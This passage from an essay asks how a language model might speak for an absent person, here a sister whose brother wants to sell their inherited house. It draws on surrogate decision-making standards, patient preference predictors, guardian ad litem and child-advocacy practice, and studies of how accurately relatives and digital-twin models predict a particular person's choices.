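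This dispute matters in practice for language models. If a daughter uploads ten years of her mother's letters and asks what her mother would want, the model will answer from the attitudes her mother had when she wrote the letters. Her mother no longer writes, so the letters don't show what she wants now. Earp and colleagues say that surrogates should look into a patient's current attitudes as far as she can express them. A model could at least ask the daughter how her mother spends her days and what upsets her.

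People without brain disease also change their minds. Wilkinson's group discusses Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal of a heart transplant made the news in 2008. She later accepted one, and at 18 she said she was glad. Wilkinson's group thinks that a prediction of what a young patient will come to want cannot count as substituted judgment, though it may help determine her best interests. They also warn of self-reinforcing preferences. If Daniel sells and Mara gets used to it, her later contentment will be partly a result of the sale, and therefore weak evidence that he was right to sell.

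### Interpretation in place of best interests

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) rejects best interests as a standard for decisions about adults. The Committee, which interprets the UN disability convention, was responding to guardianship laws that let others take over disabled people's decisions. It holds that the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace best interests when significant efforts fail to establish what an adult wants. It wants states to abolish substitute decision-making and replace it with support, such as a trusted helper, an interpreter or help with planning ahead. People who receive support keep "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

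The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities defines substitute decision-making broadly. Its definition lists three features: the law removes a person's legal capacity, somebody else can appoint the decision-maker, or the decision rests on the person's supposed objective interests. In a correction to the text, the Committee joined these features with "or", which suggests that any one of them is enough. The Committee's reasoning applies to any speaker who is tempted to replace what a person wants with what would be good for her, even though nobody has taken away Mara's legal capacity and the convention does not cover a brother's use of a chatbot.

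It gave little guidance on how to find the best interpretation. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, objects to reading "best" as "true", as though the only aim were to describe accurately what the person wants.

In Mara's case, interpretation begins with what she meant by "never sell". Taken with her other emails, the words suggest that she did not want Daniel to treat their mother's home as just an asset or to leave her out. On this reading, Daniel need not keep a rotting house for ever, but he should not sign on Friday without trying to reach her. This reading has an advantage over a forecast because Daniel can check it against the emails tonight. Interpretation is weaker when there are no words or gestures to interpret. If an unconscious stranger arrives in hospital, a "best interpretation" of his will can be little more than a guess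 about what people in general would want.

### Delegates and trustees

The delegates and trustees in the voting experiment by Fulay and colleagues come from an old argument in political theory over whether representatives should follow their constituents' stated preferences, as delegates do, or their own judgment of what is best, as trustees do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes how Hanna Pitkin refused to choose between the two in 1967. Pitkin thought that representatives must be free to act on their own understanding of their constituents' interests, and that constituents must be free to use their own preferences to judge their representatives. She held that representatives who go against those preferences must give their constituents reasons, and she would assess them by those reasons. According to the encyclopedia, she never adequately explained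 how to identify people's objective interests.

A model that follows expressed wishes is a delegate, and one that argues from best interests is a trustee. Substituted judgment fits neither role neatly, because the model does the reasoning but has to take the values from Mara. *Representation Rethought* helps explain this by dividing the contrast between delegate and trustee into three separate matters: what representatives aim at, whose judgment they rely on and how responsive they are. Each has two options, so there are eight kinds of representative instead of two. A model could aim at Mara's good while relying on her view of what that is, whether or not she ever gets a chance to correct the model.

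Pitkin's demand for reasons suits a model because a reader who saw only the votes of Fulay's models could not have known that, as trustees, they drifted towards their own opinions. If a model sets aside "never sell", it should tell Daniel that it is doing so and what new fact justifies this.

### Predicting from a population or from a person's own writing

Relatives often guess wrongly what a patient would choose, and many find the guessing painful. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) suggested that a computer might predict these choices as well or better. Researchers would ask people which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses and find out which personal characteristics go with which preferences. A doctor would then enter the patient's condition and characteristics, and the program would estimate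 how likely the patient was to want the treatment.

Their example is a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. They would count it as strong evidence that he would refuse antibiotics if 90% of similar men would refuse them in that condition. The version they tested was much cruder and used no personal characteristics. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It still predicted patients' wishes about as accurately as relatives did.

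In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal called the Patient Preference Predictor. They considered three uses for it. Doctors and families could discuss the prediction, follow it unless the surrogate objected, or follow it unless there were compelling reasons to think it contradicted the patient's values.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on one patient's own material, such as her emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaire answers, or choices in experiments designed to reveal her values. Engineers could give the medical material more influence by training the model on it more times. Doctors could then ask the resulting "digital twin" what she would want and how sure she would be. They could also ask about her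 second-order preferences, meaning how she would want others to decide for her. Mara's request to talk first is a preference of this kind.

The paper opens with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population predictor might indicate that most young women like her would refuse further tube feeding, while a model trained on her own writing might indicate that she would want it to continue.

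An ordinary chatbot with twelve of Mara's emails falls between the two designs. On questions the emails don't cover, the chatbot acts as a population predictor, but without the survey that would show whose preferences it is using.

### The critics and the 2026 replies

Critics of the population version said that even accurate predictions would rest on the wrong evidence. A woman's age and education are not her reasons for refusing a feeding tube, and respecting her means basing the decision on her own reasons. The personalised version partly meets this objection. In their 2026 paper, Earp's group imagines a model citing an email that a patient called John wrote after a friend's father had a stroke. In it, John said he would never want to be kept alive in such a state. His family could read the email and decide how much weight to give it. However, a model can give a good reason that had little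 to do with its prediction.

In the same paper, Earp and colleagues answer the published objections to the personalised predictor. Several critics distrusted social media posts, in which people present a flattering version of themselves. Earp and colleagues reply that developers could use interviews and questionnaires instead, and that people also perform for their doctors, for instance by playing up their religion or their devotion to family. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox feared that a fine-tuned model would fall back on the majority view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that depends on how engineers do the fine-tuning, and quote another commentator's advice to "build them and find out".

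The predictor's accuracy will be hard to test. Earp's group admits that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who never recovers, and that a patient who does recover may see things differently afterwards. They would test the predictor mainly on healthy people's answers about imagined illnesses. Such tests could usefully show that it predicts those answers better than relatives do, but it would remain uncertain whether the answers match what people want when they are really ill.

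The two sides also disagree about where to spend money. Funer and Hempeler want developers to put more effort into helping people plan and write directives while they can, so that fewer patients need a prediction. Earp's group answers that decades of campaigns to encourage this have achieved little, and cites a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life treatment decisions. Funer and Hempeler accept that the results have been mixed but think digital tools could improve them.

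Two other commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggest that the predictor could draft a directive while the person is still well enough to correct and approve it, which would serve both aims. Once she approved it, the directive would be her own decision, although the model might have given her some of the ideas, as Choo's team found with ACPAgent.

### What surrogates want

Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) reviewed 16 publications in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* and found that scholars have made more arguments against AI predictors than for them. Prospective patients are more supportive of them. In a survey the review cites, 78.9% of 1,169 people would want doctors to use a predictor if an accident left them unable to decide.

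For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), Howard, Rivlin and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Of these, 21 would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. One liked having "a roadmap" instead of a blank page. According to the abstract, the other five rejected it because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests, but the detailed results give that reason for only two of them. Another doubted that anyone could supply accurate information about a patient with no close family, and one feared that the algorithm would discriminate.

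Supporters and critics mostly agreed that the surrogate's judgment, not the patient's preferences, should determine whether and how to use the tool. In earlier research, most patients had put their own preferences first. Howard and colleagues recruited their participants through clinicians who knew them, so the sample may be unusual, but it is easy to understand why people who have to live with the decision would want the surrogate to make it.

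Daniel may feel the same, since he is the one who has to sign. But if he chooses a standard after reading the emails and the surveyor's report, he can choose the one that lets him sell. It would be fairer to Mara if he chose the standard before seeing the model's answer under each one.

### Which standard first?

In medicine, the usual order is expressed wishes, then the person's likely choice, then best interests. A model could follow the same order, as long as it considers how good the evidence for a wish is, not just whether there is any.

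The evidence is strong when the person spoke recently, about this decision, and knew the main facts. The model should then argue for what they said, even if it expects them to change their mind. Mara's request to talk first nearly meets these conditions, but "never sell" does not, because she knew nothing about the rot. When the evidence is weak, the model should say what the person seems to have meant and what they would probably choose. When there is no evidence, it should say so. It can still tell Daniel what would matter to most people in Mara's place, but it should not present this as her view.

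The model may need to represent members of a group differently. It can argue from the words of the eight night workers who stated a preference, but it should not count the other six on either side.

This order has several weaknesses. Someone has to grade the evidence, and a decision-maker with a stake can usually find a new fact that makes an old wish look out of date. Daniel's surveyor may be right about the roof, but the finding also suits Daniel. In dementia cases, the order puts a clear directive above a contented present life, which Dresser would reject. The UN Committee would remove the last step for adults, and when a model applies that step, its own opinions can be mistaken for the person's interests. A sister who cared only about Mara's welfare would object that the order gives welfare too little weight, and she might think it cruel to argue for "never sell" at the cost of Mara's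 savings.

That last objection is easier to answer because Daniel, not the model, makes the decision. He has the surveyor's report, so if the model stays too close to what Mara wrote, he can easily point out what she did not know. But if the model tells him that she would have agreed to sell, he has little reason to doubt it, and Mara, the only person who could correct it, is at sea.

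## How guardians ad litem and other advocates divide the task

Family courts have worked on this problem for decades. A judge who must decide where an abused or neglected child will live learns about the child mostly from people who want a particular outcome. The parents usually want the child back, and the state agency wants its plan approved. Courts therefore appoint someone to speak for the child, but American states still disagree about whether that person should argue for what the child wants or what would be good for them.

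### From appointment to recommendation

A guardian ad litem is someone a court appoints to protect the interests of a child or incapacitated adult in one case. Since 1974, US states that want federal child-protection grants have had to provide one for every abused or neglected child whose case reaches court. QIC-ChildRep, a federally funded project on children's lawyers, quotes the job description Congress added in 1996, which requires the guardian to learn about the child's circumstances and needs "first-hand" and then advise the court on what would be best for the child.

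Condelli (1988), in *Technical Appendices*, a volume of a US government study, describes the guardian's work hearing by hearing. The court usually appoints the guardian at the first hearing, which may concern the child's emergency removal from home. The guardian then interviews the child, the parents, relatives, foster parents and any doctors or therapists, and reads the records. Before the next hearing, the guardian may try to broker an agreement, such as letting the child go home if the parents accept treatment. At that hearing, the judge decides whether abuse or neglect took place, and the guardian can call witnesses and question those called by others.

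If the judge finds abuse or neglect, the court holds another hearing to decide where the child will live and what help the family will get. Before that hearing, the guardian may visit the foster home and attend the professionals' meetings about the case. At the hearing, the guardian recommends a plan. The guardian repeats this work before each later review.

Guardians have often done much less than this. Condelli cites a 1982 review of 16 demonstration projects, which found that guardians did not routinely investigate and rarely called witnesses or introduced their own evidence.

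Guardians ad litem don't have to be lawyers. In 1977 a Seattle judge, David Soukup, raised money to train members of the public for the job, and these Court Appointed Special Advocates, or CASAs, spread across the country. Moore (2021), in *Guardian Ad Litem Representation of Children in Florida Dependency Courts*, describes a team made up of a volunteer, a case worker and a lawyer. The lawyer represents the guardian programme, so the child may still not have a lawyer of her own.

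### The lawyer who takes instructions

A client-directed lawyer treats a child much like an adult client, giving advice and then arguing for whatever the child decides. The advice can include trying hard to talk the child out of a bad idea. Atwood, in *Representing Children Who Can't or Won't Direct Counsel* (2011), quotes the American Bar Association's 1995 standards for abuse and neglect cases, under which the lawyer owes a child the same "undivided loyalty, confidentiality, and competent representation" as an adult.

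Confidentiality affects what a child can safely say. A guardian investigates for the court, so anything the child says may appear in the guardian's report. A client-directed lawyer may not lie to the judge, but must generally keep what the child says private unless the child agrees to disclosure. The American Bar Association's model rules make an exception for preventing death or serious injury.

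### Carmela wants to go home

In *A Response to the Recommendations of the UNLV Conference* (2006), Robert Harris describes an eleven-year-old he calls Carmela. Harris was the public guardian of Cook County, Illinois, and his office represented more than 10,000 children in and around Chicago.

Carmela had been to the emergency room three times in two months with severe diabetic crises and had nearly died. Her mother and grandmother helped with her daily insulin and checked her blood sugar twice a day, but both seemed to have serious cognitive difficulties. Staff suspected that Carmela, an honours student, could talk her mother into giving her far too much sugar. Carmela loved her mother, worried about her and wanted to go home at once. The doctors feared she would die there, and nobody could provide enough help to make the home safe. The state asked for temporary custody.

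If Carmela has only a best-interests guardian, the judge hears the guardian recommend, with the doctors' support, that she not go home yet. The judge also hears that she wants to go home, as one fact among many. If Carmela has admitted to the guardian that she wheedles sweets out of her mother, the judge probably hears that too.

A client-directed lawyer argues to the judge that Carmela should go home now. The lawyer can point out that she is bright and attached to her mother, who has kept up the injections, and can press the state to find a nurse instead of a foster home. The state and the doctors present the evidence of the danger. The lawyer doesn't mention the sweets unless the threat to Carmela's life is serious enough to justify breaking her confidence.

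Harris's lawyers act as both attorney and guardian. The same person tells the judge what Carmela wants, her reasons and her strengths, then explains why going home now could kill her and asks for extensive services first, so that she can return safely later. If the court appoints two people instead, each makes a full argument to the judge, and neither has to undercut their own.

Harris objects that a strictly client-directed lawyer might have to argue for a return home that would probably fail and cause Carmela's death. But the state and the doctors will make sure the judge knows about the diabetes, and only her lawyer has much reason to build the best case for sending her home. When Daniel talks to a model, he already knows why he wants to sell, but nobody is making Mara's argument. This is a reason for the model to behave more like the client-directed lawyer.

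### Whose judgement is it?

Critics say "best interests" is so vague that guardians can apply their personal views about how families should live. *Changing the Discretionary Nature of Appointing an Expressed Wishes Child's Attorney* (Sprick, 2021) adds that a child's view can disappear even when the guardian reports it.

Sprick's invented example is John, a twelve-year-old in Washington, D.C. His mother is depressed and out of work, and has been sending him to school without lunch money. John wants to live with her. His guardian prefers the father, with whom John has no real relationship, and tells the judge about the father's three-bedroom home. Witnesses describe the mother's illness and her small apartment. The guardian mentions John's preference only at the end. The judge notes it and sends him to live with his father.

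Sprick made up the whole story, including the judge's decision, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. But it does show how little a duty to report wishes may achieve. The guardian told the truth about what John wanted, but called no witness who might have made it sound reasonable. A model could treat Mara the same way by writing five paragraphs on the price and then one sentence saying that she would prefer to wait.

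Sprick would require the court to appoint a second lawyer when the child and guardian really disagree about the aim, the child is old and mature enough to weigh the options, and no serious incapacity prevents the child from doing so.

Harris replies that a child can have a preference without being able to direct a case. The UNLV conference, a 2006 meeting of children's advocates in Las Vegas, had concluded that children over seven can usually direct their lawyers. Harris cites developmental research finding that school-age children struggle to weigh evidence about more than two variables at once and to reason from facts that contradict what they believe. Adolescents do better but can feel overwhelmed and act on impulse. Harris therefore treats capacity as a matter of degree and rejects any fixed age at which children begin directing their lawyers.

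Harris still considers the child's wishes important. In another of the office's cases, six-year-old Jamie had spent most of his life with foster parents who hoped to adopt him, and several professionals supported adoption, but Jamie wanted his mother. Harris argues that ignoring his wish could itself damage his interests, and that lawyers under every model of representation should tell the court what the child wants. In 2003, however, fewer than a quarter of state statutes listed the child's wishes among the factors in a best-interests decision.

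Harris also argues that the critics' complaint about personal values applies to client-directed lawyers. He quotes Donald Duquette, a law professor who thinks these lawyers have just as much discretion and use it in private. They decide whether a child is competent, and they can steer the child's choice during a confidential conversation, whereas a guardian's recommendation can at least be challenged in court. Harris was defending his own office's way of working, but the point is good, and it applies to language models because a model that claims only to pass on Mara's wishes still chooses which email comes first.

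### One advocate, two advocates or none

American courts and professional bodies disagree about whether a child's lawyer should follow the child's directions or argue for the child's best interests. The American Bar Association's 1995 standards for abuse and neglect cases favoured lawyers who follow the child's directions, and let a lawyer argue for the child's "legal interests" if the child could not or would not take a position. Its 2003 standards for custody disputes between parents allowed courts to appoint a lawyer to argue for the child's best interests instead.

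An Illinois appeal court held in 2005 that one lawyer may act as both defence counsel and guardian for the same child, because the two roles often do not conflict. It called the arrangement "financially and functionally prudent". Harris agrees on the financial point and finds it hard to justify paying two people only because their roles might conflict. If a conflict becomes unmanageable, the lawyer may have to give up one or both roles.

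Kentucky's Supreme Court divided the work differently in Morgan v. Getter (2014), a custody case in which a parent had wanted to question the guardian about a recommendation. The court held that a guardian ad litem acts as the child's lawyer, who argues and examines witnesses but does not testify or file a report. A "friend of the court" investigates and makes recommendations, and the parents can cross-examine that person. A judge who needs both can appoint two people, but nobody should do both jobs in one case, because a guardian who did could include untested evidence in an argument.

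The American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers went furthest in restricting what advocates may do. Its 2009 standards for custody cases say that courts should appoint a child's lawyer only "to advocate for the outcome desired by the child". If the child cannot give instructions, the lawyer should try to refuse the appointment, and "may not advocate for any outcome". The academy would also bar other court-appointed professionals from giving opinions on the outcome unless they qualify as experts under the rules of evidence. It was mainly concerned with the limits of a lawyer's job, though advocates of children's rights had reached similar conclusions for different reasons.

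Atwood thinks this leaves the youngest children with too little protection. Even for a baby, a lawyer can use witnesses and documents to show the judge what the child's life is like, and can shield the child from harm caused by the litigation. Atwood also defends lawyers arguing for a particular result when a child cannot choose one, and notes that most states allow this in custody cases.

The academy's rule is too strict for infants, who still need someone to notice, for example, that a proposed home has no heating. It suits adults who are out of reach much better. The five night workers who did not answer the survey can all speak for themselves, so a model should not invent a position for them, though it can still tell the manager what a rotating shift would involve.

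### Do advocates help?

Researchers have mostly measured what happens to children after a court appoints an advocate. They often look at "permanency", meaning leaving foster care for a lasting home with parents, adopters or a guardian. The evidence is hard to interpret because courts tend to give advocates to the children in the most trouble.

Condelli's *National Evaluation of the Impact of Guardians Ad Litem* compared five arrangements, including law students, private lawyers and volunteers, at nine sites in six states. With so few sites, the effect of an arrangement is hard to separate from the habits of the local court. Moore cites a second federal study, published in 1994, in support of Florida's team, and says it favoured guardians who could draw on lawyers, volunteers and case workers together.

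*Evaluation of CASA Representation*, a 2004 study by Caliber Associates, clearly shows the selection problem. It used a national survey of 2,831 children, about 430 of whom had a volunteer. Caseworkers had rated 40% of the children with volunteers as being at severe risk, compared with 14% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for age, earlier abuse and other recorded differences, 89% of children with volunteers in closed cases had still spent time in care outside their homes, compared with 18% of those without. Volunteers are unlikely to have caused a gap that large, and Caliber Associates attributed at least part of it to remaining differences between the children. Children with volunteers received about one more service on average, but the two groups did not differ significantly in new reports of abuse.

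In a separate analysis of 577 cases, the odds that the court accepted everything a volunteer recommended were more than four times as high for male volunteers as for female ones. The men may have had easier cases, but the result also fits Alcoff's warning that audiences hear the same words differently depending on who says them.

Cynthia Osborne and colleagues at the University of Texas studied 31,754 foster children for *The Effect of CASA on Child Welfare Permanency Outcomes*. They weighted the data so that children with and without CASA volunteers would be similar in recorded characteristics. Children with volunteers had lower odds of reaching a permanent home and of returning to their parents. Among children who did not return, those with volunteers had higher odds of adoption. Kathleen LaValle, who runs the CASA programme in Dallas, objected that volunteers don't decide how cases end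 and that the study drew broad conclusions from small differences. Weighting also cannot correct for unrecorded factors, such as a judge's sense that a case was going badly.

*Expediting Permanency* (Zinn and Slowriver, 2008) used a better comparison group, from Palm Beach County, Florida. A legal aid project there represented foster children aged twelve or under, but had to turn some away because its parent organisation had previously acted for a relative, for example in a divorce. The study compared 1,201 children the project represented with 132 it had turned away for this reason. According to state records, represented children left care for permanent homes at 1.38 times the rate of the others. In court files for a smaller sample, the figure was 1.59. Most of the difference came from adoption and long-term custody, and the rate of return to parents did not differ significantly.

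It is unclear whether the children wanted this. The project's lawyers were supposed to follow their clients' expressed interests, but the children were four years old on average, and some were infants. Social workers complained that the lawyers pushed for adoption too early, and one said they did not seem to believe "that people can change". A baby can't tell a lawyer what it wants, so the lawyer must decide what to argue for on some other basis, even if the role is defined as following the client's expressed interests.

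The randomised evidence is about training lawyers. *Evaluation of the QIC-ChildRep Best Practices Model Training for Attorneys Representing Children* (Orlebeke, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in which 264 lawyers in Georgia and Washington State were randomly assigned either to get a two-day course and regular coaching or to go without. Court staff then assigned children to lawyers from a list that alternated between trained and untrained ones. Across 4,274 children, those with trained lawyers were no more likely on average to reach a permanent home. In Washington, however, children with trained lawyers were 40% more likely to reach one within six months of entering care. That result appeared only when the researchers analysed the early months separately, and they found no such difference in Georgia, so it needs repeating.

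QIC-ChildRep's *Children's Justice* reports an awkward result for client-directed representation from the same experiment. In Washington, where lawyers are meant to follow the child's instructions, trained lawyers said their advocacy matched the child's wishes less often than untrained lawyers did. The trained lawyers may have become better at spotting children who did not understand the choice, talked more children into changing their minds, or simply answered the survey more honestly. The first two explanations support Duquette's claim that client-directed lawyers exercise a good deal of private judgement.

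Other results are more encouraging. *QIC Empirical Research & Policy Recommendations* reports that teams of lawyers and social workers brought substantial benefits in QIC-ChildRep's random-assignment study in Flint, Michigan. Washington Courts evaluated a programme that provided lawyers for children and found evidence that it could improve the children's experience of court and shorten cases. The state legislature voted in 2021 to extend the programme to every county.

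Faster adoption is a poor measure of how well a child was represented if the child wanted to go home. QIC-ChildRep similarly objects to judging children's lawyers by the results the state wants, since nobody judges defence lawyers that way. Many of the 21 young people Zinn and Slowriver interviewed felt they had little control over their cases, but many also said that having an adult advocate in court made it less frightening to be there. One thought the adults were all trying to find out what was best for him, "even though their opinion is not the same as mine".

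### When the person cannot give instructions

Advocates in Britain have developed methods, which they call non-instructed advocacy, for representing adults who cannot say what they want. An advocate might, for example, represent a sixty-year-old man with a severe learning disability and no speech when the council wants to move him to a cheaper care home across town.

An advocate using a rights-based approach checks whether the council has followed the law, for instance by assessing the resident's capacity properly and considering less restrictive options. The advocate can do this without forming a view of what he wants, but the checks would be much the same for anyone else in the home. A person-centred advocate spends time with him and the people who know him to learn about his habits and attachments, such as spending every morning at a window overlooking the bus depot. What the advocate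 learns is specific to him, but the advocate could misread it.

A witness-observer advocate reports only what the person does. If a man stopped eating for two days after visiting a new home, the advocate reports that without claiming he hated the home. This helps keep the advocate from inventing the man's views, but the council can still dismiss the two days as unrelated to the visit.

With a watching brief, the advocate mainly asks questions. Asist, an advocacy organisation in Staffordshire, built the method around eight areas of life, including relationships, choice and being part of a community. The advocate might ask the council how the person will keep seeing his only friend, or what it will do if he becomes distressed. The council has to give reasons, and the advocate doesn't have to claim to know what the person wants. Experienced officials can answer such questions without changing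 anything, so advocates often combine this method with the others.

If the man has no family or friends for the council to consult, the law gives him an Independent Mental Capacity Advocate, a role that the Mental Capacity Act 2005 created for England and Wales. Except in emergencies, the health service or council must bring in an advocate for any adult who lacks capacity, has only paid carers to speak for him, and faces serious medical treatment, more than 28 days in hospital or more than eight weeks in a care home.

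The advocate may meet him in private and copy relevant health and care records. The Act requires the advocate to help him take part as far as he can, work out what his wishes, feelings and values would probably be, and find out what alternatives exist. For medical treatment, the advocate can ask for a second opinion. The council still decides what is in his best interests, but it must take the advocate's report into account. The advocate can challenge the decision, in court if necessary.

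This role suits a model better than the American guardian's does. The advocate represents the person's interests in the decision, and someone else weighs them against everything else and is responsible for the result.

### What a model can borrow

A model can easily copy many of these habits. It can set out Mara's wishes separately and support them properly before it turns to anything else. It can keep evidence apart from argument, as Kentucky requires, so that Daniel can check the three passages without reading through the argument. If someone gives it the warehouse's attendance records, it can act as a witness-observer and report that absences rose the last time the company tried rotation, without claiming to know why.

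The watching brief may be the most useful method because it works with little evidence. The model can ask Daniel questions instead of guessing how Mara would react to the offer. It can ask whether anyone has tried to get a message to the ship, what he would lose by asking the buyer to wait a month, and which of her belongings are still in the kitchen. He can answer these questions tonight, and any answer might change his mind.

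An AI model also makes two advocates affordable. Daniel can open one conversation for the case Mara would make and another for an assessment of her interests, which removes the Illinois court's and Harris's objection about money. But both conversations would use the same emails, and probably the same model with the same biases, so they would be much less independent than two people.

The rest of the job depends on powers a model does not have. It cannot visit Mara, speak to her without Daniel present, demand the thirteenth email, question the surveyor under oath or appeal if Daniel ignores it. Software could supply a little of this, for example by giving an absent colleague a private way to send comments before a meeting, but it would not make the model independent of its user. Florida moved its guardian programme out of the court system in 2004 because the programme had been reporting to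 the judges it appeared before. Daniel has more control over the model than those judges had over the programme, since he can reword his request until he likes the answer, or end the conversation.

A guardian who never met the child would at least have to explain why to a judge. Nobody will ask the model for an explanation, so it should tell Daniel that it has read twelve emails he selected and has not spoken to his sister. It should not call the result a guardian's report.

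## How accurately people and models predict a particular person

Anyone who speaks for an absent person has to guess at some point what that person wants. Daniel's model will have to guess early, because Mara never mentioned a price. Even people who know the person well can guess wrong. A guardian can misjudge what a child wants after visiting the child, reading the file and questioning the doctors, and a husband can be wrong about his wife after forty years of marriage. Researchers have compared relatives' guesses with patients' own answers for decades, and in the last few years they have run similar tests on language models.

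### How well relatives guess

In the usual experiment, a researcher describes an illness to a patient and asks which treatments the patient would want. A relative, acting as the patient's surrogate, separately predicts the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, with little chance of waking, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart the heart if it stops. A systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues covered 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Over 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question.

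Neither of the two most commonly recommended remedies made surrogates more accurate. Surrogates whom patients chose did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have assigned, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve predictions. Several studies found doctors even less accurate than relatives. Shalowitz and colleagues also tested their crude population rule, based only on the patient's chance of recovery, on a set of mostly easier scenarios. The rule was as accurate as the relatives, predicting correctly in 78.5% of cases compared with their 78.4%.

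In dementia research, the evidence on whether talking helps is more mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 26 studies of surrogates' predictions and found accuracy ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates who had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the patient had nearly twice the odds of being right. In another study, of 2,750 pairs, no kind of advance planning lowered the odds of a mistake.

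A surrogate's accuracy may depend more on what they learn than on whether they had a conversation with the patient. In a study of 14 pairs, every surrogate who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia correctly predicted the patient's preferences, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. Those who were wrong may have known the patient well enough but pictured the illness wrongly.

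### Guessing from oneself

Many wrong guesses come from projection, which means using one's own preferences as a guide to someone else's. In *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (2001), Angela Fagerlin and colleagues asked surrogates what the patient would want and what they would want for themselves. The surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patients'. Similarly, a study of 235 pairs in the review by Clayton and colleagues found that surrogates made more mistakes when they and the patient disagreed about how good life would be with a given illness.

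Projection is often reasonable because husbands and wives tend to want similar things, and so do brothers and sisters. A person who knows little else can start from his own view, but this fails when the two people differ. Daniel needs someone to put Mara's side because they seem to differ about the house, so his own feelings are a poor guide to hers on that subject.

In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley report 25 experiments in which telling people to put themselves in another person's place didn't help them judge that person more accurately. Some participants got this instruction and others didn't, and they then tried to read emotions from faces, spot fake smiles and lies, or predict what a spouse would like to do. Most people questioned beforehand expected the instruction to help, but if anything it lowered accuracy, and it occasionally made people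 more confident. Participants who took the other person's perspective relied less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. In the final experiment, people who learned the other person's views by talking to them did become more accurate.

Imagining someone's view draws only on what one already believes about them, while a conversation can add new information. Daniel could spend all evening picturing Mara's reaction to the offer and learn less than he would from ten minutes on the phone with her closest friend. Prompting a model to imagine itself in Mara's position has the same limit, because it adds no facts about her.

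### What a good score can hide

Simulation fidelity is how closely a digital twin's answers match the real person's, and researchers score it in several ways.

Raw agreement is the share of answers the twin gets right or, on a numbered scale, how close it comes. Relative agreement is raw agreement divided by the person's own consistency. People often answer the same question differently a few weeks later, and it seems unfair to expect a model to match someone better than she matches herself. If a twin matches 70% of a woman's answers and she repeats 80% of them, its relative agreement is 0.875. Correlation across people measures, for one question at a time, whether the people who gave higher answers also received higher predictions. It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real answers, and 0 when the two are unrelated.

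Suppose researchers ask a hundred people who have each inherited half a house whether they would sell at a fair price, and eighty say yes. A model that says yes for everybody has 80% raw agreement. If people repeat their own answers 90% of the time, the model's relative agreement is 0.89, a high score for a model that could give the same answers without reading anything about anyone. Researchers count its correlation as zero because its answers never vary, and it is wrong about all twenty people who want to keep the house.

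Now suppose a better model reads each person's emails and predicts that twenty of them will refuse to sell. It correctly identifies ten refusers, misses the other ten, and wrongly adds ten people who would have sold. With twenty mistakes, its raw agreement is also 80%, but its correlation is about 0.38, and it now argues for the position that half of the refusers actually hold.

The people who would refuse to sell need a representative most. A model that assumes Mara would sell does her little harm if she would, but if she is one of the twenty who would refuse, it leads Daniel to believe wrongly that his sister agrees with him. Individuation, the part of fidelity that separates this person from the average person, is therefore what an absent person most needs from a model. A model can get a high agreement score without any individuation.

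### A thousand interviews

The best-known figure in this field comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and behaviour, took a personality test, and played games in which they could share or keep real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole interview, about 6,500 words on average, into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

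Using full interviews, the model matched 69% of people's survey answers. People matched 81% of their own answers when asked again, and the ratio of the two gives the widely quoted relative agreement of 85%. When the model had only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, relative agreement was 71%. When a random 80% of each interview was deleted, it fell only to 79%. Short summaries that left out how participants spoke did almost as well as the full text, so the model was mostly using what people said rather than how they said it.

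Park and colleagues later revised the study and retitled it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that the revised figures for relative agreement on the General Social Survey are 74% with demographic facts alone, 83% with an interview, and 86% with both an interview and survey answers.

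The model can therefore reach most of the 83% with only a few facts that each person shares with millions of others. With demographics alone, the model falls 26 percentage points short of matching people as well as they match themselves. The interview closes 9 of those points, about a third of the gap. That is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than a score of 83% or 85% suggests.

The interviews did not improve predictions in the money games. These games are the part of the study most like Daniel's problem, because they involve real money and somebody else's share of it.

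### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had answered more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other topics. They invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from online privacy and luxury goods to hiring by algorithm, and measured 164 outcomes. A model, usually GPT-4.1, tried to predict each person's new answers from their earlier ones. For comparison, the researchers also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about the person, and with no information about them.

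| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
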